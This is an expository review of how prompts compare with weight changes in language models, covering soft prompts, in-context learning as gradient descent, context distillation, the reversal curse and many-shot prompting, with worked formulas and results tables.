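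For the mixture of two coins, no kind of prefix reached the best possible performance in either network, and lengthening the soft prompt from 6 vectors to 25 didn't help. Full fine-tuning did reach it, as did LoRA on the transformer. The Bayesian argument doesn't strictly apply to soft prompts, because they aren't coin tosses, but they still failed in the case where the argument implies that prompting should fail. In an untrained transformer, soft prompts came fairly close to the best possible performance on the same mixture, but their performance fell rapidly on sequences longer than the 50 tosses used to find the prompt.

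The result depends on the prior. A predictor trained only on coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3 will keep giving the two biases equal probability after a balanced prompt, because its training included no fair coins. The result also depends on the vocabulary. These networks take only heads and tails as input, so a prompt cannot say in words that the coin is one of two. Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt can select any mixture if the training sequences began with a short program specifying the mixture that followed. They call this construction artificial, but it seems less so for language models, whose training data contain many descriptions of a task followed by text that fits the description.

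### Do language models update like this?

If language models were not even roughly Bayesian, the argument would tell us little about them. In a controlled setting they appear to be. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025)

 gives one example. The transformer in that paper learned from regression problems whose ideal solution is known, and the coefficients implied by its predictions reproduced those of the ideal Bayesian mixture.

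Large models trained on ordinary text follow the rule more loosely. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models start with biased expectations about coins but update them in a broadly Bayesian way. They also found that the tosses in the context outweighed an explicit instruction about the coin's bias. So describing a task in words may overcome the prior less effectively than the artificial construction suggests.

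*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of seven open models with the formula (1 + h)/(2 + n) over 100 tosses. The models came from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had between 3 and 70 billion weights. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and the larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1. The smaller models could also give visibly different predictions depending on whether the tosses arrived one per message or all at once. The Bayesian account is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of a prompt's effect on a model, but a poor guide to the size of that effect.

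### Deeper layers

The attention result is exact only for the first layer. There, a prefix shifts the output at each position, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from the shifted vectors, so its attention pattern can change. In the simplest case, the prefix takes the same share α at every position and nothing lies between the two attention layers. The match between positions i and j in the second layer, before the exponential, then becomes

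score′ᵢⱼ = (1 − α)² scoreᵢⱼ + α(1 − α)(fᵢ + gⱼ) + constant

where fᵢ depends only on position i and gⱼ only on position j. The constant and fᵢ add the same amount to all of position i's scores, so they cancel out. The term gⱼ does not, and it allows a prefix to make every position attend more to, say, large digits. What the prefix cannot do is add a new term that depends on both positions together, such as "attend to digits equal to this one". The counting task needs just such a rule. Fine-tuning can add one by changing the query and key matrices, or indirectly by changing the MLP layers in between, as the successful LoRA did.

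Real models have dozens of layers with MLPs between them, and a prefix's effects become harder to describe with each layer. Petrov and colleagues say that they mostly studied toy problems and that the extent of the limits in large models is an open question.

Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *ReasonCACHE*, that frozen weights are less of an obstacle in larger models. They trained prefixes for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. The prefixes matched or beat LoRA on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the prefix scored 41.9% and beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the set has only 198 questions, so a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance. On AIME, a mathematics competition, no method improved on the original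 model's score of about 13%.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a prefix can have an advantage over LoRA in a single attention layer. They count the new directions in which each method can move the layer's output. For LoRA, this number is limited by its rank or the number of independent directions in the input, whichever is smaller. For a prefix, it is limited only by the number of prefix vectors, which is often larger. In their example, a prefix of two vectors lets the layer sort tokens into two classes, which LoRA cannot do at any rank.

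This is compatible with the sorting experiments, because the two studies measure different things. In the example, the correct output for each token depends on that token alone, so pulling each one towards the right fixed vector is enough, whereas in the counting task the output depends on how the tokens compare with one another. Both base models had also already read a great deal of mathematics and science, so the prefixes may have helped them use skills they already had. For someone who can only type prompts, it matters more that ordinary worked examples gained little. On GSM8K, the best prompt made of examples scored 44.8 points below the trained prefix.

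### Writing out the steps

The models that sorted digits had to answer immediately, but a chat model can use a chain of thought. If it can sort a list in ascending order and reverse it, it can sort in descending order in two steps, even if it has never done so in one. The limit on new operations still applies to each step, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of steps. According to Gupta and colleagues, written-out reasoning may also help LoRA, because the extra tokens add independent directions for the weight update to work on.

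Models that program well in Python can still do poorly in obscure languages, even with the full documentation in the prompt. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on five languages that are rare in public code and difficult by design, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved all 80 test problems in Python. With the documentation alone, no model solved more than 6.2% in any of the obscure languages, and adding three solved examples raised the average by less than one percentage point. Even with error messages from running the code and up to five attempts, the best score was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4. *EsoLang-Bench* concludes in its workshop abstract that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training.

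The researchers then gave coding agents a workspace and the ability to run programs. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, report that the agents adapted by metaprogramming, which means writing programs that generate other programs. For example, an agent can write Python code that generates Brainfuck instead of writing Brainfuck directly. This combines trained skills, as Petrov and colleagues would predict, but it overcomes much of what looked like an inability to learn a new language from a prompt.

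### When is a task new?

The claim that prompts do not teach is hard to test when a model can combine old skills this widely. If a prompted model succeeds at an unfamiliar task, one can always say that it combined old skills, and if it fails, that the task was truly new. This was not a problem with the sorting models, because the researchers knew everything the models had been trained on. Nobody knows a large language model's training data that completely, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to say what counts as substantially new at that scale.

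Similarity to familiar material seems to matter. *EsoLang-Bench* cites *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. *EsoLang-Bench* attributes the contrast with its own results to Pyth's resemblance to Python. Ordinary tasks can also be difficult when they depend on information found only in the context. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new knowledge from the material provided and apply it, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of 1,899 tasks. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

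Neither benchmark compares prompting with fine-tuning, so low scores don't show that changing the weights would have worked better. A model might fail at Brainfuck because the language is hard to write, however the model learns it. A fairer test would compare a model given the documentation and examples for a newly invented language in its context with a copy fine-tuned on the same material.

In theory, broad enough training could remove the second limit. Genewein and colleagues consider an ideal predictor whose prior gives some weight to every computable pattern. No computable task is new to it, and a suitable prompt can make it approximate any of them as closely as desired, including the mixture of two coins. But the prompts in their proof may have to be very long, and they grow with the required accuracy and the length of the text to predict. Whether short prompts would be enough is an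 open problem, even for this ideal predictor.

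## Is a prompt equivalent to a temporary change of the weights?

A prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer's output as a small change to its weights, but the change differs for each token the model processes. In general, no single set of new weights reproduces the prompt's effect exactly. Engineers can still train a model to behave roughly as if the prompt were there, and in some experiments the trained model has scored higher than the prompted one. The proofs of this equivalence start with a prompt and find a matching change to the weights, so they don't show that every fine-tune has a matching prompt.

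### In-context learning as gradient descent

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, measures the error on some examples and changes each weight slightly to reduce that error. In 2022, three research groups proposed that a transformer does something equivalent when it reads examples in a prompt.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave the simplest construction. Suppose the task is to find a number w such that y = wx, and the prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of η, changes w by

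Δw = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at 0, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and η is 0.4, then w becomes 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2. The prediction for x = 3 is therefore 6. The same prediction comes from

prediction = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

which gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. This is the attention formula without the softmax, with xᵢ as the keys, yᵢ as the values and x as the query. A layer of this simplified "linear attention" can thus produce the prediction that a training step would have led to, while its own weights stay fixed. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on random regression problems, it ended up with weights that matched the construction. Models with more layers matched several steps of gradient descent or improved on it.

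*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a different construction, which uses several layers, including MLPs, for one step of gradient descent. In its experiments, small models behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones came closer to the best possible solution of the regression problem. This result fits the Bayesian account of prompting at least as well as it fits the gradient descent account.

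*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to language models. Without the softmax, the examples in a prompt add (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q to the attention output, where kᵢ and vᵢ are their keys and values and q is the query. The sum in brackets is a matrix that stays the same for every query, and gradient descent builds its weight updates from sums of the same form. In tests on GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, using up to 32 examples, in-context learning corrected 86% and 89%, respectively, of the answers that fine-tuning on the same examples corrected. This is weak evidence that the methods work alike, because the prompted models were much more accurate overall than the fine-tuned ones (92.7% against 73.9% on one sentiment test with the smaller model) and would have answered most of those questions correctly even if the methods worked differently.

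Dai and colleagues also reported that the two methods moved the attention outputs in similar directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the measurement with untrained models, which cannot learn in context. On a set of film reviews, the similarity was 0.17 for the trained model and 0.18 for the untrained one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A second measure, based on attention patterns, was higher for the trained model on only three of five datasets. Deutch and colleagues also point out that gradient descent sends information about the error from later layers back to earlier ones, whereas each layer of a model reading a prompt receives information only from the layers before it.

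*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objects that the successful demonstrations used models trained specifically on regression problems, or weights that researchers had chosen by hand. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald's construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Gradient descent on a batch of examples also gives the same result whatever their order, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt changes LLaMA-7B's predictions. Even training methods that process examples one at a time were less sensitive to order than LLaMA-7B was. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis for language models.

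### A different weight change for every token

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a weaker claim, but one that holds for ordinary attention with softmax. They showed that some weight change has the same effect as the prompt, without requiring that change to come from training on the examples.

Their theorem concerns one block of a transformer, an attention layer followed by an MLP. It uses four quantities:

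- A(x) is the attention layer's output for a token x when the context C is absent.
- A(C, x) is its output for the same token when C is present.
- δA = A(C, x) − A(x) is the shift that the context causes.
- W is the first weight matrix of the MLP.

The block then gives the same output without the context if we add to W the matrix

ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A(x), which must not be zero. Since W δA is a column and A(x)ᵀ is a row, their product has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA correction. The proof takes one line:

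(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + W δA = W A(C, x)

The rest of the MLP receives exactly the same numbers in both cases, so it produces the same output. Many other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. The computer never calculates ΔW when it processes a prompt. The theorem shows only that the two calculations would give the same result.

The formula contains x, so the update depends on the token being processed. To see why this matters, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and suppose the context shifts the attention output by δA = (0, 1) for each of three queries. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of a matrix.

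| A(x) | Output needed, W A(C, x) | Exact update for this query | Output with the shared update [0 0; 1 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | [0 0; 1 0] | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | [0 0; 0 1] | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | [0 0; ½ ½] | (1, 3) |

Each query has its own exact update. Only the matrix [0 0; 1 1] works for both of the first two queries, because a 2 × 2 matrix is determined by what it does to (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the third query, this matrix adds 2 to the second number when it should add 1, so no fixed matrix works for all three.

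Adding the constant vector (0, 1) would work for all three, but only because δA is the same for each of them in this example. In a real model, the shift depends on how much attention each token gives to the context and on what else that token attends to, so a constant vector fails too.

The system prompt for the retailer's chatbot is therefore equivalent to a long series of different weight changes. In a model with 32 blocks, a reply of 100 tokens would require 3,200 changes, plus those for the customer's message.

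The single-block formula leaves out some parts of real transformers. Most designs also add the attention output directly to the MLP's output. Dherin and colleagues handle this by changing both W and a bias, a constant vector that the block adds at the end. They extended the theorem to stacks of such blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, where the outputs of the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the formula to every position in the text and to the usual arrangement of normalisation steps. This version covers the generation of one token at a time.

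The theorem is too general to explain much about how a model uses its prompt. It holds for a prompt of random words, for a network with random weights, and for designs without attention. Dherin and colleagues also show that if a prompt's tokens arrive one by one, the resulting weight changes take the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of added changes can take this form if the error to minimise is chosen to fit. Their regression experiment is more informative, because it found that the implicit updates in a trained transformer pointed in much the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples.

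The theorem also doesn't remove the limits on what a prefix can do in a single attention layer. The column W δA contains only what the attention layer has already extracted from the prompt. If the model's attention can't compare digits with one another, the equivalent weight change can't add that ability.

### Writing a prompt into fixed weights

A company might still want to replace a long prompt with one permanent change to the weights, to avoid paying to process the prompt with every request. An exact replacement usually doesn't exist, so the company would need to know how much of the prompt's effect an approximate one preserves.

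Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, calculate a compromise directly. They run the model on sample texts with and without an instruction and record, for each token i, the attention output aᵢ without the instruction and the shift δᵢ that the instruction causes. For each layer they then find the matrix M that minimises

Σᵢ ‖M aᵢ − W δᵢ‖²

They also add the average shift to a bias. Researchers already steer models by adding such averages, called steering vectors. For the three queries above, the best matrix without a bias is [0 0; ⅔ ⅔]. It adds ⅔ to the second number for the first two queries and 1⅓ for the third, so it is off by ⅓ each time.

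Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. With only ten sample texts, the model with changed weights matched the prompted model perfectly at adding and multiplying short lists of numbers. When rewriting toxic comments politely, it left 6.2% of them toxic, compared with 6.7% for the prompted model, but preserved the meaning somewhat less well. It did much worse at naming capitals, with 47.6% accuracy compared with 79.0% for the prompted model. The method could also store a made-up dictionary of 32 entries with 91% accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply when questions had a different format from the sample texts.

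Context distillation uses ordinary training instead. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the prompt c in its context, and another copy, the student, does not. Training adjusts the student's weights θ′ to reduce the difference between their predictions:

KL( p(y | c, x, θ) ‖ p(y | x, θ′) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Askell and colleagues used the method in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022, training the student on a fixed set of texts, typically written by the teacher. A student trained this way can go wrong when it continues from its own text, because it was trained only on the teacher's.

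In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) address this by having the student write the replies during training. The teacher, with the prompt in its context, supplies the probabilities that the student should have given at each token. They also reverse the order of the two distributions in the KL term, which penalises the student for giving high probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher. They distilled system prompts for medical questions and for detecting harmful posts, as well as notes that a model had written about how to solve earlier problems.

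| Source | Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Changed weights, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazzawi and colleagues | French words into English, Gemma 3 1B | – | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Mazzawi and colleagues | Capitals of countries, Gemma 3 1B | – | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | Medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Harmful posts, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
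| Ye and colleagues | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 53.9% |

In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the student kept all of the prompt's benefit and outperformed the teacher. The older form of distillation also beat the prompt in these three tasks. But a student that outperforms its teacher is not an exact copy of it. Training used many inputs from the same task, so the student may have improved through training on the task as well as from the prompt. Side effects were small. In another experiment, with a game called Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B's score on an unrelated test of following instructions fell from 67.3% to 65.4% with the older method and to 66.7% with the new one.

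The student has to train without the prompt. *P^2O* (2026) used optimised prompts to help Qwen3-4B find good solutions during reinforcement learning. With context distillation, which removed the prompts from the training text, the model averaged 65.2% on six benchmarks without them. When the prompts stayed in the training text, the model learned to depend on them and averaged 55.6%, which was worse than reinforcement learning without any such prompts (60.5%).

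Distillation can also compress a long document without changing the weights. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a prefix to replace the keys and values that a model would store for every token of the document. The model first generates questions and answers about short pieces of the text. Training then adjusts the prefix until the model's predictions match those it makes with the relevant piece in its context. Across several tests on long documents, these prefixes matched the quality of putting the full text in the context and used 38.6 times less memory. Making one for an 8-billion-weight model took about half an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

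A prefix trained only to predict the document's text let the model recite the document almost perfectly, but the model did poorly on other kinds of questions about it. A model can therefore store a text without being able to use it as it would if the text were in the prompt.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also stored a document in a LoRA, which allows a comparison between a prefix and a change to the weights. As the LoRA grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge unrelated to the document, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With a prefix of similar size, it fell only to 54.3%. The LoRA was also worse at the task, which was to translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook. In this experiment, the weight change reproduced the prompt's effect less faithfully than the prefix did and had larger side effects.

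### Measuring context and weights in bits

These experiments compare scores on particular tasks. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, propose a common unit for what a model gains from data, whether it reads the data in its context or learns them by fine-tuning. If the data raise the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, the gain in bits is

gain = log₂ (probability with the data / probability without the data)

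Doubling the probability is worth one bit. Chlon and Huang prove that the average gain is always the sum of two terms minus a third:

average gain = I(Q; Z) + KL(P ‖ p₀) − decoding loss

Z is the memory that the model builds from the data, which is the stored keys and values for a prompt and the new weights for a fine-tune. I(Q; Z) is how much information this memory holds about the correct answer Q. The second term, the prior repair, measures how far the model's initial probabilities for the answers, p₀, were from their true overall frequencies, P. The decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best predictions possible from the same memory.

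Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be at any of four depots and the data give its location. Without the data, the model gives each depot a probability of 1/8 and gives the other half to answers that are never correct. With the data, it gives the right depot a probability of 1/2, which is four times as much, a gain of 2 bits. The location contributes 2 bits because it picks out one of four equally likely depots. The prior repair contributes 1 bit because knowing only that the answer is one of the four depots would double the probability of each. Decoding loses 1 bit because the model gives the right depot a probability of only 1/2 even after reading the answer. The total gain is therefore 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits.

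Examples with random labels contain no information about which answer is correct, but they can still improve a model's answers, partly because they show what kinds of answer are possible.

The formula also limits how much better fine-tuning can be than prompting with the same data. If all the data fit in the context, the stored keys and values preserve all the information in them. Fine-tuning can then do better only by using that information better, and its average advantage can't exceed the prompted model's decoding loss. If the data don't fit, the prompt has to leave some out, and fine-tuning can do better by storing more. But a full fine-tune writes into the same fixed number of bits that already hold everything the model has learned, whereas a prompt doesn't change those bits.

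Chlon and Huang also derive a minimum amount of information that context distillation must store. Fixed weights can reproduce a model's prompted answers only if they store at least as much information about the prompt as those answers reveal. This is a minor obstacle for short prompts, because even a small LoRA can store far more bits than the retailer's system prompt contains. So when distillation preserves a short prompt's effect poorly, as in the test on capitals, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

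The formula holds for any model, provided that the memory depends only on the data and on unrelated randomness. However, its terms are hard to measure in ordinary language, where the true probabilities of answers are unknown. Chlon and Huang therefore tested the limits it gives on artificial regression problems for which they could calculate every term. They compared prompting with fine-tuning in 64 settings, using a transformer with 104,194 weights. In 25 settings they could tell from the limits alone which method was better, and the measured results agreed each time. Prompting did better when all the examples fit in the context, but when the model could read only the last eight, fine-tuning overtook it once there were 128 examples to learn from.

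Chlon and Huang also tested models for tables, three-dimensional shapes and air pressure on wings, but GPT-2, from 2019, was the only language model on which they compared context with weights. With four passages of Shakespeare in its prompt, GPT-2 predicted new passages 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token worse than a copy fine-tuned on the same four. The passages fit in its context, so GPT-2 failed to use at least that much of the information in them. The gap may well be smaller for newer models, which use long prompts much better, but this experiment doesn't measure how much smaller.

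## Given the same examples, does a model learn more from its context or from fine-tuning?

Given the same data, a model usually does better with the data in its context if it has to draw conclusions from stated facts, and better with fine-tuning if it has to pick up a pattern from many samples. In one experiment, a model answered almost every question correctly with the facts in its context and almost none after fine-tuning on them.

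### Why the early comparisons disagreed

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) and Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) concluded that fine-tuning works better than in-context learning, while Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) and Yin, He and colleagues (2024) concluded the opposite. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attributed much of the disagreement to unequal conditions. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods using different models or different numbers of examples. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned for only one epoch (a single pass through the training data), and Awadalla and colleagues for two to five. That is probably too few, because when Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned models for up to 50 epochs, the median best result came after 7.5 epochs for the Llama 2 models and after 37 for Llama 3.

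Other researchers compared a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one. The result may help someone choose between those two models, but it doesn't show whether a model learns more from the same examples through prompting or fine-tuning, because the models also differ in size.

Mosbach and colleagues came closest to a fair test. Ghosh and colleagues object that this test scored only how the model handled correct answers, which depends on the input format and the model's earlier training as well as on what it learned from the examples. This objection seems stronger for raw probabilities than for accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues also found fine-tuning better when they used one of the same datasets, which asks a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

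### The reversal curse

Fine-tuning can teach a model a fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some sentences put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions like who composed that piece. Other sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model never gave the right name when asked questions like who directed that work, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name.

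Larger models, a larger dataset and extra facts that appeared in both orders did not help. Yet a model that has "A is B" in its context can easily work out "B is A". Berglund and colleagues also trained a soft prompt on the facts, leaving Llama-7B's weights unchanged, and it failed in the same way. So the important difference may be whether the model trains on a sentence or reads it, rather than whether the fact is stored in the weights or the context.

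A similar asymmetry appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training data presented the names.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure with a one-layer transformer whose weights work like a table of links between names. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the link from Alice to Bob but not the link from Bob to Alice, so every candidate gets the same score when the question is about Bob's wife. The paper proves that adding sentences with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", breaks the tie. In a real model with a billion weights, this raised success on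 reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

Training on both orders works better still. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), it made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions, which suggests that the models had learned inverse relations and failed only because of word order. But a model that passes the test may have stored the fact twice. Training models to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence also reduces the reversal curse, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that such models store the two directions as separate entries.

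The model probably avoids the problem when the sentence is in its context because attention lets it retrieve either part of the sentence from the other. When it processes the words "A Journey Through Time" in its prompt, it can already attend to the name before them. When a later question mentions the title, the model can attend to those words and retrieve the name.

### The same facts in the context and in the weights

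Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) make the fullest comparison of learning facts from context and from fine-tuning, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They put whole training sets into the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and also fine-tuned the model on them. The facts were invented, so the model could not have learned them earlier. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

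One training set contained 3,600 sentences about celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. Another had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated with ten different openings. A third had 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The largest had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. It kept the structure of the real world but replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes".

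| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Training set in context | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed celebrity facts | Near zero | Near ceiling | About as good as context |
| Reversed nonsense comparisons | Weakest of the three | Somewhat better | Much better than plain fine-tuning |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Reversals within the articles | Above chance | Better | In many cases better than context |
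| Categories with only one stated fact | Poor | Hardly better | Still poor |

The fine-tuned model's near-zero score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. The model consistently chose names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, where the correct name never appeared. Part of the gap therefore reflects this learned bias, as well as the model's failure to reverse the fact.

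Plain fine-tuning did better on reversals in the articles, presumably because other sentences helped indirectly. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can associate eagles with birds without reversing anything. Similarly, some syllogisms have a valid conclusion that a model can reach by linking words that occur together. This doesn't work for most forms of syllogism, which may be why putting the examples in the context helped so much more than training on them.

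The last row of the table shows a limit of both methods. The researchers told the model only which larger group a category belonged to, then asked about everything that follows from that. Having the articles in context gave the model almost no advantage.

The two methods did not get exactly the same data. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because longer contexts interfered with the model's answers. The documents repeated many facts, so this left out less than seven-eighths of the information, but if anything it put learning from context at a disadvantage.

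They then had the model use its context to generate more training data. It rephrased and reversed individual sentences. It also received the full training set along with one document, and wrote out everything that followed from that document in light of the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences closed most of the gap with in-context learning and often surpassed it. The original documents already implied every valid inference, but fine-tuning on them alone had not enabled the model to use those implications.

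What comes before a piece of information in the training text also matters. Splitting the augmented documents into single sentences improved training, perhaps because a model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text has already made predictable. *New News* (2025) found an extreme version of this effect when it fine-tuned models on material the models had written about news items. Questions and answers were consistently the best material, but placing context before the training text eliminated almost all of the learning.

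A smaller experiment tested a procedure instead of facts. Gemini had to transform formulas by invented rules, under which 3x² becomes 5x⁴ and "sin" becomes "meep", and then apply the rules to new combinations. With few examples, it did better when they were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding examples to the context made little difference, but fine-tuning on more examples steadily improved the results. Fine-tuning on eight examples also worked better if each answer began by naming the types of function involved. Naming them after the answer did not help, so the benefit probably came from writing out a step before answering.

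### Learning an invented language

Ghosh and colleagues tested a different skill, recognising the grammar behind a set of strings. In their languages, a starting symbol expands through several levels of rules into a string of digits. One rule, for example, produces "3 1" half the time and "1 2 3" the other half. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings, either as training data or as a list in the context, with no instructions in either case.

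To measure learning, they compared new correct strings with nearly correct ones, made by adding, deleting or replacing a single token. A model that has learned the grammar should assign higher probability to the correct strings. The score, AUC, is the chance that it does so for a randomly chosen pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both strings in a pair are evaluated with the same prompt or the same fine-tuned weights, so a general shift in the model's probabilities doesn't affect the AUC.

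With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99, whatever its size. In-context results varied much more. With 32 strings, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Newer and larger models were not always better, since Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B. Among models with about 7 billion weights, fine-tuning usually scored higher than prompting, by a margin that grew with the number of strings, although three models scored nearly as well with prompting alone.

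This advantage disappeared when the grammar changed. After the models had learned one language, Ghosh and colleagues tested them on five others with between one and five altered rules. For instance, "1 2 3" might become "1 3 2". The two methods performed about equally, doing well with one changed rule and poorly with more. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend using the context in such cases because it leaves the model's general abilities intact. In their test on ordinary sentences, fine-tuning also did better on kinds of text that were not in the training data. They attribute the different result to how hard it is to say how much two kinds of ordinary text differ.

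Replacing the digits with tokens that rarely appear in ordinary training data also sharply reduced in-context scores, even though the grammar stayed the same. Fine-tuning was much less affected. Similarly, Gemini's in-context accuracy on the reversals dropped considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. A model seems to need some familiarity with the tokens before it can learn a pattern in them from a prompt, while fine-tuning can teach both.

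The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look, because the tasks differed. Gemini can already infer the reverse of a fact when the original sentence is in its context. A list of digits doesn't state the grammar behind it, so the model has to estimate the grammar from many samples, and repeated small updates to the weights are well suited to that. The models differed too. Ghosh and colleagues used base models with at most 13 billion weights, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used a commercial model trained to follow instructions. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, learning from context did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tasks, including syllogisms.

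### Where more examples stop helping

Early models could fit only a few examples in their context. When contexts grew to hundreds of thousands of tokens, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) and Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tried hundreds or thousands of examples and found that accuracy often kept rising. Bertsch and colleagues also found cases where this many-shot prompting beat fine-tuning. However, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) points out that early many-shot research concentrated on classification, which requires little reasoning.

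In later experiments, adding examples eventually stopped helping. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a dataset much like the retailer's problem, in which a model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types of request. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per type, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total. Shuffling the examples changed accuracy by two or three percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B was more accurate than the smaller model when both had fewer examples, but the smaller model caught up with more examples, and the larger one got worse at the longest prompts.

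Choosing examples well was more effective than adding more. The best result in the comparison of selection methods came from only 77 examples, picked for their similarity to the message in question. As the number of examples grew, similar ones became less useful because they repeated one another, and random selection then worked better.

The curve flattened much sooner on difficult science questions. Adding worked solutions raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy until there were about four, after which it levelled off and then fell. More examples clearly helped with extracting information from documents, but improved translation only slightly. Upasani and colleagues suspect that examples compete for attention, which would fit the memory limit that Meyer and colleagues proved. The simpler explanation is that later examples add little to what the model has learned from earlier ones.

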